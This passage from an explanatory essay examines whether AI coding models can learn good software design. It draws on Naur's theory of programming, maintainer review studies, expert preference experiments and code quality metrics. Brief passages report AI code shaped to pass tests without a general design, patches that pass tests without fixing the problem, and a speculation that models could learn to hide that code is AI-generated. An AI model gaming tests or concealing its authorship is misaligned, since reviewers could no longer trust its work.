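The article on Cook's site gives a simpler reason for hope, which is that programs can already check many aspects of code quality, so model developers could reward models for these much as they do for passing tests. But the aspects that are easiest to check often have the least to do with taste. The checks Zhong and colleagues wrote include a maximum line length and a maximum number of branches in a function, and all 12 report subclasses would pass both. A signal based on real refactorings is closer to design, but it rewards agreement with one developer's decision, and Thillen and colleagues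 acknowledge that other decisions may be just as valid.

An imperfect signal might still be much better than none. Tests are imperfect too, and training on them has made models far better at writing code that runs. If this view is right, rewarding good structure should improve a model's designs, including in programs unlike the ones it trained on. Without such a reward, models should improve faster at passing tests than at design. Kadam's finding that maintainability rises with general capability doesn't refute this view, but it is evidence against any version in which training on tests teaches nothing about structure.

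### Good design depends on knowledge outside the code

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur made the classic argument for this view in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that the main product of programming is the understanding that programmers build up as they work, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, borrowing the word from Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do certain things well and can also explain and justify them and answer questions about them.

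Naur drew on two cases he had seen himself or heard about first-hand. In one, a group had written a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Another group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. They had the annotated source code, much written discussion of the design, and the original group's agreement to advise them.

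The newcomers' proposals still ignored facilities built into the compiler's structure, even though the documentation discussed them at length. They suggested patches that would have destroyed the structure's simplicity. The original programmers spotted these problems instantly and proposed simple solutions that used the existing structure. Other people later took over the extended compiler without the original programmers' advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but additions had made it useless.

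The other case was an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on their own knowledge of it and on the annotated source, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help them. Programmers who ran the system at particular sites had documentation and full guidance but regularly had problems that the first group solved easily.

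Naur identified three things that people with the theory of a program can do and that documents can't fully convey. They can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world. They can justify why each part is the way it is. A justification may appeal to design rules, but somebody still has to judge that those rules are relevant. And they can see how a new demand resembles something the program already does, which is how they find a change that fits.

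There are usually many ways to make a working change. Some extend the theory and others are patches, and Naur concluded that only somebody with the theory could tell the difference. Calling a program well structured means comparing it with other programs that would have behaved the same way, and those exist only in the programmer's mind. The seven-part reporting program, for instance, can look well structured next to the 12 subclasses and needlessly elaborate next to a single function call.

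Naur held that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if computers still run it. He argued that a new team can't recover the theory from documentation alone, and he advised such teams to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh. The programmer who blogs as ezyang (2025) treats model-written code similarly. He is willing to throw it out and start again because his time went into understanding the problem, and he keeps that understanding.

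Many coding agents are in the position of Naur's newcomers whenever they start work. The developer Mark Heath points out that each session begins fresh, so an agent often has to relearn what it found out before.

One step in Naur's argument now looks mistaken. He held that nobody could write down criteria for the similarities that programmers perceive, any more than for those between human faces or tunes, and he concluded that a program's theory is inseparable from human beings. But computers have since learned to recognise faces from examples, without written criteria, so a machine can learn a skill that is hard to put into rules. This objection doesn't affect the compiler case. The newcomers there presumably had plenty of general skill but lacked knowledge of that particular compiler, which no amount of general training would have given them.

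Perhaps somebody could have written that knowledge down after all. In a 2011 discussion of Naur, Barn and Clark argued that a program may have several theories and that people must be able to state them independently of the program. If so, a team could give its theory to a model as text, or the model could ask for it. Beyond the Prior describes waking in a dark void with no memories and an order to build an analytics dashboard. The sensible response would be to ask how many users the dashboard has to support and what the business does. The post therefore treats it as a failure of taste when a model needs someone else to supply the context.

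In *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?*, Zhang, Wen and Tempero (2026) compared student projects with model-written ones and concluded that people should still guide how a program divides into classes and what each class is responsible for. Their evidence supports this conclusion better than it supports Naur's explanation, because the models didn't use information they had. The assignment was a board game, and the models often had no classes for some of its main parts, even though the written requirements mentioned those parts.

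Agents at Anthropic wrote a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner (2026), who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the compiler's repository and its history. He found a conventional architecture, much of it familiar from LLVM, that was in place from the first major commit. He compared the result to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project.

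He was more interested in its mistakes. Several design choices seemed to him aimed at passing the tests, where a person would have built a general abstraction, and he doubted that the compiler would work well on programs very different from those in its test suite. He argues that models produce solutions typical of what people have already written and do best when success is measurable, but "good design is hard to quantify". He expects engineers to spend more of their time choosing abstractions and deciding what software should exist.

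Compiler design is unusually well documented, so the agents' success with the overall architecture fits this view. The faults are more ambiguous, because we would also expect code shaped to fit its tests if the problem were the reward. Lattner also has a commercial interest. His company, Modular, sells tools to developers, and his essay ends by inviting readers to work there. He was judging agents from early 2026.

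If missing knowledge is the main problem, models should do worst when the best design depends on facts that nobody has given them, and more capable models should do only slightly better in those cases. Experienced programmers who are new to a project should struggle with the same cases if they have the same documents.

### The norms serve human readers

Maintainability depends on who maintains the code, and Mechanical Orchard's *Maintainable for whom?* considers the case where models do. It gives three reasons companies want idiomatic code, which it calls social and practical, not technical: a person may have to finish what the model started, people trust code they can read, and some organisations aren't ready to rely on models. Nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces, and perhaps one day nobody will need to read a model's code either, provided thorough tests show it works.

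Mechanical Orchard uses AI to modernise old business software, so it would benefit if customers cared less about how generated code looks. But the post also explains where the comparison with compilers fails. Tests cover only what someone thought to test, and when a system breaks in production, people still have to work out why. For now, the post recommends code that suits both people and models, with clear boundaries between parts and plenty of tests.

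In *Does code quality still matter?*, Mark Seemann (2026) argues from the limits of human cognition. Programmers avoid long methods and obscure names because people can hold only so much in their heads. They avoid duplicated code because nobody can mentally find every copy in a whole program. A computer may be able to do this, so duplication might not be a problem for a model that could reliably find all the copies and change them together.

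If an agent never missed a copy of the emailing code, much of the case for composition in the reporting program would disappear. The case would still hold for Bloch's counting set, because a change to Java's own code could break it, and an agent searching the program would find nothing wrong. So if people stopped reading code, the reasons for the maxim that concern readers would no longer apply, but those that concern changes in dependencies still would.

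Seemann doesn't claim to know how things will turn out. He imagines a future programming language made for models, and thinks that even there, some ways of organising a program would probably make it harder to change than others. Models could then build up technical debt (extra work caused by earlier shortcuts) that people wouldn't understand and couldn't help fix.

Others are more confident. Kellogg (2025), in *AI generated code is slop, and that's a good thing*, starts from Karpathy's description of model-written code as "slop" and argues that all code should be slop, including code written by people. Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, reports that a workflow with heavy testing and no code review produced much higher quality than any review-based workflow he has seen. He adds that his early career at a company with strong testing may have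 biased him. *AfterVibe* (2026) describes a method for extracting a specification from a program made by chatting with a model, then checking the specification by having a model regenerate the code. The paper ends with the hope that specifications will replace code as the main thing people write.

Valentina Servile (2026), in Thoughtworks' *Should we still design code for humans?*, found software engineers divided at an event in Switzerland in mid-2026. Some reviewed every line their agents wrote. Others worked on specifications and automatic checks, and weren't much concerned with the code as long as it passed.

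Servile sides with those who still read the code. In her experience, agents make more mistakes in tangled code and use more tokens trying to understand it, which she thinks is because they learned from code that people had organised for other people. She also doubts that specifications can replace code, because a specification precise enough to settle every design question would amount to a program in a more ambiguous language. Unlike a compiler, which gives the same output for the same input, she argues, an agent asked for the same feature five times will probably produce five different designs, so somebody has to judge them. She admits to a conflict of interest, as a programmer explaining why programming is still necessary. Thoughtworks is also a consultancy that sells software engineers' services.

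Heath, who sells a course on refactoring, gives a more mechanical explanation. Agents mostly find their way around a program by searching for words, so inconsistent names slow them down, and they are likely to miss something when code is scattered over many files. A class with a single responsibility lets an agent read everything relevant without filling its limited working memory with other code. These are good reasons for clear names and small, focused classes, though better search or a larger memory could weaken them. The argument about names is also irrelevant to the choice between composition and inheritance.

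Ayende, in *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, argues against having agents rewrite a program whenever its structure gets in the way. Code that has been in use for a while has held up under review, testing and real use, which a replacement has yet to do. Users also come to depend on behaviour that no specification mentions, such as the order of items in a file. A well-structured program lets an agent make a small change and leave the rest alone. This argument would still apply if only agents read the code.

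Jackson thinks some of the norms were wrong all along. He objects to a founding idea of object-oriented programming, that each piece of a program's work belongs to an object representing something in the real world. In a restaurant booking system, one of his examples, making a reservation involves a user and a time slot and creates a reservation. The code could go in the class for any of these, and Jackson argues that there is rarely a compelling choice, so programmers often choose arbitrarily. He would organise programs by function, separately from the things they describe.

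Jackson thinks language models repeat the practices that got human programmers into trouble, and he expects them to produce huge amounts of code that is nearly impossible to maintain. Unlike Seemann, he thinks people and models would benefit from the same improvements in structure. But if he is right, a model that perfectly learned today's taste would also learn some bad habits. For example, Zhang, Wen and Tempero treat it as a fault when a program has no class for one of the main things named in its requirements, a standard close to the principle Jackson wants to abandon.

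The view that norms serve only human readers differs from the others in predicting that, as agents improve, the extra effort they need to change messy code rather than tidy code will shrink towards zero. Human reviewers' objections should then stop predicting which programs will cause trouble later.

### Where the views part

Whether models can learn design taste depends largely on how much experienced programmers agree about design. If two maintainers of the same project often disagree about the same change, a model can learn little beyond one person's preferences, and a reward based on their verdicts would be mostly noise. If Naur is right, people who know a project well should agree more than outsiders do.

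People who want to change the training also need a way to score design, which raises the question of whether anybody can specify taste. They don't have to write a list of rules, since a model judge could learn from examples of good and bad decisions. But the scoring has to favor the seven parts when they suit the company's plans and the single function call when they don't.

For anyone who thinks asking for good design is enough, the main question is whether models apply the principles they can explain. If a model explains the maxim well but doesn't follow it until somebody mentions design, better prompts could help. If it needs the prompt to specify the classes, or can't identify what is wrong with a program when asked to improve it, the problem is with the model rather than the prompt.

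A related question is whether instructions or training can teach a model a norm that it will also apply to programs unlike the ones it learned from.

The last question is whether bad structure still causes problems once agents maintain the code. If agents can change the 12 subclasses as quickly and safely as the seven parts, most of the practical reason for teaching them the difference disappears, at least for programs that no person has to read.

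## How far experienced programmers agree, and what they reject

METR's 2026 study of maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, is the closest look so far at what experienced programmers accept and reject.

### A blind review

METR recruited four maintainers from three Python projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one works on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one works on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches (sets of proposed edits) by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged into their code. METR did not tell them where any patch came from, though it concedes that they could sometimes have guessed.

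The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR treated 68% as a full score and divided the models' acceptance rates by it. For example, if a model passes the tests on 60 of 100 problems and the maintainers accept 25 of its patches, the gap between tests and maintainers is 35 points. Dividing 25% by 0.68 gives about 37%, which reduces the gap to 23 points. The test score stays at 60% because every human patch passed the tests. These numbers are invented, but METR's average gaps were similar, at 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

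The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so chance could have moved it by about 13 points in either direction. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. In the example above, the gap would be 15 points if the true figure were 55%, and 29 points if it were 81%.

The 68% probably understates how often maintainers agree about changes. On average they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the refusals were probably requests for small corrections. They also worked without the automatic tests and style checks they normally rely on, because METR had restored old versions of the projects.

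The 68% figure could also overstate agreement, because METR did not include any human patches that the projects had originally rejected. If the maintainers would have accepted 68% of those too, their verdicts would have been unrelated to the original ones. The two scikit-learn maintainers split the patches between them, so METR has no measure of how often two maintainers agree about the same patch.

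Still, the maintainers weren't deciding at random. Before any adjustment, they accepted between a third and a half of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones.

The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so pytest's larger gap may reflect stricter standards or just a stricter reviewer.

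### Bad code and broken code

The maintainers refused some patches for reasons other than taste. METR asked for their main reason and separated refusals for poor code quality, such as code that was verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions, from refusals of patches that broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem. Some patches passed every test but still didn't work, so the 24-point gap includes bugs that the tests missed as well as objections to how the code was written.

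The models failed in different ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 got few additional patches accepted, but many of its failures were working patches with poor code, whereas its predecessor had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Claude models, so models that pass tests don't always write acceptable code.

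If training rewards the wrong thing, models should improve faster at passing tests than at satisfying maintainers. METR found a difference of 9.6 percentage points a year in that direction, but calls the evidence weak. The difference mostly disappears if one counts only the models that were the best available at release.

METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) describes in more detail why a patch may not be mergeable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. METR staff reviewed 15 of the results and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the project's tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and two had other quality problems, such as code that was hard to read or maintain. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to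 fix a patch that had passed. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks.

Much of that list has little to do with design. A project can require documentation, for example, and a model can add it when asked. For the 2026 study, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests and removed stray debugging files, so the maintainers' refusals are somewhat better evidence about the code itself.

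METR lists several limits of its study. Each model had one attempt and could not respond to a review, whereas human contributors usually revise their work. METR tested only one way of running the models as agents. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the maintainers might judge later models differently.

### Newer models

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark called FrontierCode that covers more recent models. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task and defined what "mergeable" meant in their own projects. A patch that fails any of their veto criteria scores zero, and otherwise its score depends on how many of the weighted criteria it meets, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains.

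The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports June 2026 scores of 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5 on the hardest 50 tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. Code that doesn't work can also lower a score, so these figures don't measure design alone. Because each project's maintainers set the criteria for that project, the benchmark doesn't show whether other maintainers would have chosen the same ones.

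Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal library SwiftTerm, estimates in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026) that AI plays some part in about 80% of the pull requests he gets. He writes that the early AI fixes he saw treated symptoms and weren't worth merging, but that over the past year they have come to be made in roughly the right place. This is one maintainer's impression, and he knew that AI was involved, but it suggests that METR's results may be out of date for ordinary bug fixes.

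### Why real merge rates are a poor guide

Projects accept and reject thousands of AI pull requests in public, but often for reasons unrelated to design, so these decisions are not a better source than a study with four reviewers. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, examined 8,106 bug fixes by five coding agents and found that projects had merged 65%. They then read 326 that projects had closed without merging. In 22% of these, another pull request had already solved the problem. Another 18% failed tests, 15% were wrong or incomplete, and 9% closed automatically after a period of inactivity. Maintainers rejected only 5% after a full round of review and revision. Poor design is not among the 12 reasons the paper lists, although some of the rejections may have involved it.

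An accepted change isn't necessarily a good one. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reran 30 merged fixes that agents had written to make programs faster. Nine produced no significant gain or made the program slower on the main workload.

Reviewers also judge code differently when they know that AI wrote it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers rated how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed its automatic checks. The difference was largest for refactorings, where 146 people rated the AI version lower than the human one and 21 rated it higher. For added tests, the numbers were 81 and 39. More experienced reviewers showed the same bias as others.

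Some of this caution is reasonable, because a refactoring can break something the tests don't cover, and a reviewer may want to know that a person understands the change. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who reported largely similar technical reasons for stopping a review whether the author was a person or an AI. But they wanted a human to be clearly accountable for AI code, which a better design wouldn't provide.

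In public projects, it is often impossible to tell which concern led to a rejection. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests that maintainers marked as low-quality AI work. The maintainers closed most of them without comment or review, and in some cases their only stated reason was that the code looked AI-generated. A model trained on these decisions might learn to hide that its code is AI-generated rather than to improve it.

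### Choosing between two versions that work

In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) measured agreement more directly. They hired 73 programmers to compare pairs of short Python programs that did the same job. The programs in each of the 2,944 pairs differed in amount of commenting, division into functions, algorithmic efficiency, or readability. Three programmers rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second).

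To measure disagreement on a pair, Mokhova and colleagues averaged the differences between the raters. If the three ratings are $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, the disagreement is

$$a = \frac{|h_1-h_2| + |h_1-h_3| + |h_2-h_3|}{3}.$$

One pair was a lightly commented and a heavily commented version of a Fibonacci function. The ratings were 5, 1 and 1, so the disagreement was (4 + 4 + 0)/3, or about 2.7.

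Over all the pairs, the average difference was 1.74. Two people who picked numbers from 0 to 5 at random would differ by 1.94 on average, so the experts agreed only slightly more than that. They agreed most about readability (1.49) and least about comments (1.93), where they agreed no more than random scorers would. The comparison is rough, because people don't use every number on a scale equally often. Mokhova and colleagues leave out the usual agreement statistics because they don't think these questions have a correct answer.

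One reason not to read too much into the result is that Mokhova and colleagues picked these four qualities because they expected programmers' preferences to vary. Both versions in a pair were also supposed to be acceptable, and the programs were too short to raise design questions such as composition or inheritance.

Some of the disagreement seems to come from haste. The raters judged about 90 pairs an hour, which gave them 40 seconds to read each problem and two programs. In one pair, both programs found the longest sequence of characters that two texts have in common. The first takes exponentially longer as the texts grow, so it is useless for all but tiny ones, while the second is fast enough for real use. The experts rated the pair 2, 3 and 5, where 5 strongly favours the fast program. The person who gave the 2, a slight preference for the slow program, wrote a comment praising the fast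 one.

Other raters seem to have imagined different situations. An efficient algorithm matters if the program will handle large inputs, and a simple one may be better if it won't, but the raters had to guess how large the inputs would be.

### Do models share the experts' preferences?

Five models rated the same pairs. Mokhova and colleagues measured how far each model's rating was from the experts' average, which makes a model look closer to people than it is. In the Fibonacci example, the three experts answered 1, 1 and 5, an average of 2.3, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 3. Its disagreement score was therefore only 0.7, although its answer was 2 points away from every expert's answer.

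By this measure, Qwen3-Coder-30B was closest to the experts, at 1.25. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.49 and GPT-5-mini 1.85. GPT-5-mini came closest to using each number as often as the experts did, but it often gave the wrong number for a particular pair.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the experts', where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relationship. This correlation is modest, but it is evidence that the experts' ratings were not pure noise, since no model could have predicted noise this well.

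The models' own preferences were unstable. Mokhova and colleagues asked 13 models to choose between two descriptions, such as minimal and extensive commenting, and separately between two programs that fitted those descriptions. GPT-5-mini's two choices matched 25% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 27% and Gemini 3 Flash's 35%, all below the 50% expected by chance. Many models also changed their choices when the two options were swapped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the same option in only 35% of cases. Qwen3-8B's choices matched 90% of the time, but only because it kept choosing the option in the same position.

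*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* tested another 13 models as judges of code in more realistic settings, including code completion and editing. Even the best model's agreement with developers' preferences was only 6–18% above the random baseline. The models may be poor judges, but disagreement among developers could also explain the result, because it limits how well any judge can match their preferences.

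### Agreement about the worst

Szych and Schwerk (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, studied larger programs. Over 14 prompts, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote a program that reconstructs the evolutionary relationships between species from their DNA. An automatic checker gave every program the top grade for maintainability. Ten developers, most of them experienced, then reviewed one program from each model and said which they would choose if they had to work on one.

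Six of the ten chose Claude's program, four chose DeepSeek's and none chose GPT-4.1's. They complained that GPT-4.1's program had a chaotic structure, poor comments and hard-coded values that a user should have been able to configure. The six-to-four split is what one would expect if they had no shared preference between Claude's program and DeepSeek's. But if they had chosen among all three at random, there would have been only about a 5% chance that at least one program would get no votes.

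The winning program passed two of the seven functional tests, while DeepSeek's passed five. Szych and Schwerk suggest that developers may prefer well-organised code with more mistakes to code that is harder to work with. The study had few reviewers and a single assignment, so this is weak evidence.

Their reviewers' complaints about GPT-4.1 resemble those of Erik Doernenburg, a developer at Thoughtworks, who used agents to extend CCMenu, a Mac application that shows whether a project's automatic builds are succeeding. Doernenburg (2026), in *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, wanted the application to work with GitLab, a service that hosts code. A program can send GitLab an access token to see private projects, but public ones don't need a token. The agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nevertheless wrote functions that required one. In simplified form:

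```swift
func projectsRequest(group: String, token: String) -> URLRequest
```

When other code tried to call such a function without a token, the compiler reported an error. Doernenburg pasted the error into the chat, and the agent changed the call:

```swift
projectsRequest(group: name, token: apiToken ?? "")
```

This passes an empty string whenever the token is missing. It works, but an empty string now means "no token", and every call to the function needs the same addition. Writing `String?` instead of `String` in the function itself fixes the problem, because this is Swift's built-in way to mark a value as optional. The compiler then requires programmers to handle a missing token.

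Doernenburg also had to talk an agent out of adding a cache that the program didn't need and complicated logic for a situation that can't arise in GitLab. Agents wrote new code to build web addresses in several places, though the program already had functions for this, and the new code often lacked a feature that those functions had. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote better code and needed less correction, though he still didn't consider the code high quality. He calls all this an anecdote, but he gives a reason for each objection that another programmer could check, so the objections don't depend on his personal style.

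### Arbitrary taste or a shared floor

The disagreement may mean that taste is partly arbitrary. Mokhova's experts agreed about comments no more than if they had answered at random, and METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes their own projects had accepted.

The other reading, that experts agree about bad code and differ about which good code is best, fits more of the evidence. Szych and Schwerk's developers all avoided the same program but split over the other two. METR's maintainers, who were deciding whether code was acceptable, distinguished human patches from AI ones without being told which was which. Mokhova's experts were mostly choosing between two acceptable versions, which is where this reading predicts disagreement. The boundary between bad and acceptable code isn't sharp, however, since what maintainers consider acceptable seems to vary from one person or occasion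 to another.

Missing context may explain some of the rest, as Naur's account would suggest. But none of these studies asked both outsiders and people who know a project to judge the same code, and the maintainers and hired raters answered questions too different for us to test this by comparing their results.

Disagreement can come from error or from lasting differences between people, and the two call for different training. Averaging several verdicts removes much of the noise when, for example, a tired reviewer rejects a patch they would accept the next day. But if one maintainer consistently wants small classes and another wants long functions, the average describes code that neither would write, and a model would do better to learn what each project prefers. Researchers could distinguish error from lasting differences by asking people to judge the same code twice, some weeks apart.

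On the second reading, most reviewers of the reporting program would reject the 12 subclasses if they knew that more formats were coming. They might still disagree about whether to replace them with seven parts or with plain functions. Expert verdicts could then teach a model to avoid the subclasses but would give it much less help choosing between the alternatives.

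## Whether taste can be written down as rules or scores

Experts' verdicts on code take a lot of time. The maintainers behind FrontierCode spent more than 40 hours on each task, and training a model would require far more verdicts than they could give. If somebody could write down what good design is, a computer could judge programs instead. Researchers have tried formulas, style rules, checks built for a single project, and language models as judges.

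### Measuring a class

The standard formulas come from Chidamber and Kemerer (1991), in *Towards a metrics suite for object oriented design*. They worked with software engineers who had used object-oriented design for four years, and proposed six measures of a class. Four of them are easy to calculate for this small example:

```python
class EmailedReport(Report):
    def load(self, rows):
        self.rows = rows

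    def render(self):
        return Pdf().render(self.rows)

    def set_address(self, address):
        self.address = address

    def send(self, text):
        if self.address:
            Mailer().deliver(self.address, text)
```

| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of inheritance | The classes above this one in its hierarchy | 1 (`Report`) |
| Coupling between objects | The other classes whose methods or variables it uses, leaving out inheritance | 2 (`Pdf` and `Mailer`) |
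| Weighted methods per class | Its methods, each weighted by complexity | 5 |
| Lack of cohesion in methods | Pairs of methods that share no variable, minus pairs that share one | 2 |

A method's weight is usually the number of independent paths through it. The `if` gives `send` two paths and the other methods have one each, so the weights add up to five.

The lack-of-cohesion formula in the table is a later version, which Basili, Briand and Melo (1995), in *A Validation of Object-Oriented Design Metrics as Quality Indicators*, put to the test. If $p$ pairs of methods share no variable and $q$ pairs share at least one, the score is

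$$\max(0,\; p - q).$$

Four methods make six pairs. `load` and `render` share `rows`, `set_address` and `send` share `address`, and the other four pairs share nothing, so the score is 4 − 2 = 2. This is a fair warning, because the class does two unrelated jobs. If the programmer adds a constructor that sets both variables, it shares a variable with each of the other methods. The number of pairs that share a variable rises to 6, while the number that share nothing stays at 4. The score then drops to 0, its minimum, even though the class still does two unrelated jobs.

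Basili and colleagues concluded that the measure barely distinguishes one class from another, because at least half of the 180 classes they measured scored 0. Other researchers have redefined it several times, and *Evaluation of Software Product Quality Metrics* (2020) warns against comparing values from different definitions.

It is also unclear which scores are good. Chidamber and Kemerer thought deep inheritance made a class more complex, but they generally preferred deep hierarchies to broad ones because depth encourages reuse. Their coupling measure leaves out inheritance, so following the advice to "favour composition over inheritance" worsens a class's coupling score. If `EmailedReport` held a `Report` object and called its methods, its depth would fall from 1 to 0 and its coupling would rise from 2 to 3, but those scores don't show whether the design would be better overall.

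In a study by Basili and colleagues, several of the measures helped predict which classes had faults, and they did so better than older measures of code. Eight teams of students wrote the same video-rental system, and experienced professionals tested the results. The faults were ones that functional tests could find, so the study doesn't show that the measures can rank programs that already pass those tests.

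### A perfect score for one class

Here is the reporting program again, written as a single method:

```python
class Program:
    def run(self, rows, fmt, destination):
        if fmt == "pdf":
            text = make_pdf(rows)
        elif fmt == "html":
            text = make_html(rows)
        elif fmt == "csv":
            text = make_csv(rows)
        else:
            text = make_text(rows)

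        if destination == "email":
            send_email(text)
        elif destination == "printer":
            print_out(text)
        else:
            save_file(text)
```

The class inherits from nothing, uses no other class and has only one method, so its inheritance depth, coupling and lack of cohesion are all 0, the best possible scores. A reviewer might not mind the class at this size, but those three scores would still be 0 if the method grew to 10,000 lines.

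The version with `run` even scores better on complexity. Its five conditions give `run` a weight of 6. The version built by composition totals 9 because it has nine methods without conditions (one in each of the seven parts and two in `Report`), each with a weight of 1.

This isn't peculiar to the example. If class $P$ has $n_P$ methods, class $Q$ has $n_Q$, and $c$ of them are the same, merging the two classes gives

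$$n_P + n_Q - c$$

methods, which is never more than the separate classes had between them. Chidamber and Kemerer showed that the same holds for all six of their measures, and remarked that dividing a design into more objects might therefore increase its complexity. Anyone who tries to minimise the totals will end up with one class.

Asking a model for well-designed code can worsen the code's scores for cohesion and coupling. In their comparison of student and model-written board games, Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for the game 90 times without design advice. The median result was a single class of 108 lines, with a lack of cohesion of 0 and a total coupling of 4. When they asked for classes based on the concepts in the requirements, with small methods and low coupling, the median result had four classes. Its average lack of cohesion rose to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1, and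 its total coupling tripled to 12.

Other measures showed the opposite result. The advice reduced average complexity per class from 38 to 12 and roughly halved the number of code smells per thousand lines. Because measures can conflict in this way, Zhang and colleagues recommend looking at several together.

Commercial tools combine many measures into one grade. *COMPASS* (Meaden, Jarosz and colleagues, 2025) used one of these tools, CodeScene, to grade solutions to 50 programming-contest problems by Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. The grades had a correlation of only 0.09 with the share of tests passed. This could mean that CodeScene measures something the tests miss, or that its grades are mostly noise. All three models averaged between 89 and 93 out of 100, so the grades do little to distinguish them. Similarly, the automatic checker that Szych and Schwerk used gave every program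 its top grade.

### Rules that a program can check

Zhong and colleagues took their rules from Ruff, a tool that checks Python code against more than 800 rules of style and good practice. They merged overlapping rules, added some about documentation, and removed those that Gemini 2.5 Flash already followed more than 90% of the time with no drop in the number of tests it passed. The remaining 30 rules form the VeriCode collection, with nine on style, nine on program logic, six on documentation, four on error handling and two on libraries. One rule limits the number of branches in a function, and another requires a particular documentation format.

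They then attached five rules to each of 2,195 existing programming problems and tested 31 models, the newest from 2025. When the prompt included all five rules at once, Claude 4 Opus did best on practical problems, following all five in 47% of cases. GPT-5 did best on contest problems, with 41%.

These figures look worse than they are, mostly because occasional lapses add up across rules. Claude 4 Opus followed each rule about 86% of the time, and at that rate it would follow five independent rules together in $0.856^5 \approx 46\%$ of cases. Adding five rules also reduced the models' success on functional tests by about 6% on average.

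Zhong and colleagues wanted to measure what they call the "vibe check", a user's sense that code feels right. They compared models' test results and how well the models followed 30 rules with ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The two measures combined predicted a model's coding rating better than either did alone. But the comparison is between whole models, and a better model tends to do better at many things, so the result doesn't show that voters cared about these rules.

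A bigger problem for judging taste is that the prompt contains the rules. A model can keep every function under four branches because the user asked it to, without judging whether any of them is too complicated.

The branch limit catches a problem in `run` that the class measures miss. Zhong and colleagues count seven branches in it and recommend a limit of between two and four. But moving the two chains of conditions into separate methods would satisfy a limit of four and still leave every format and destination in the same class. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of check can't assess maintainability or the design of interfaces between parts.

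### Checks built for one project

Zhu and colleagues avoid general rules. Each of the 21 C++ projects in their benchmark, Needle in the Repo, has its own structural check, written by people who knew what a good solution to that task would look like. They started from established design principles and sorted the ways a change can damage a program into nine dimensions:

| Dimension | What should stay true after the change | Tasks | Solved |
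|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership | One part controls changes to shared data | 2 | 58.7% |
| Change locality | A small new requirement needs a small edit | 3 | 47.8% |
| Side-effect isolation | Logging and file access stay out of the core logic | 2 | 47.8% |
| Testability | Tests can control the clock and random numbers | 3 | 44.9% |
| Extension structure | New behaviour doesn't need special cases | 2 | 41.3% |
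| Reuse | New code uses what the project already has | 3 | 31.9% |
| Interfaces | Callers needn't know which subtype they have | 2 | 26.1% |
| Responsibilities | Separate concerns stay in separate parts | 2 | 15.2% |
| Dependency control | Modules depend only on what they need | 2 | 4.3% |

In 11 of the projects, each request applies to the code left by the previous one. The model sees the project and a plain request that doesn't mention design. It has to pass the functional tests and the structural check without seeing either.

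The 23 set-ups solved 36.2% of the tasks on average. The best two, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 running as agents, solved 12 of 21 (57.1%). Stronger models have since replaced both. The success rate was 53.5% on single requests and 20.6% on sequences. No set-up solved every task on extension structure, reuse, responsibilities or dependency control.

A low score here often reflects broken code rather than bad design. About half of the 483 outcomes didn't compile or failed functional tests, and the agents couldn't find this out because Zhu and colleagues let them read files but not run anything. In both dependency control tasks, for example, Zhu and colleagues report that models typically began the right abstraction but didn't carry it through the whole project, which broke the code. The 4.3% is therefore weak evidence about whether the models recognised the right design.

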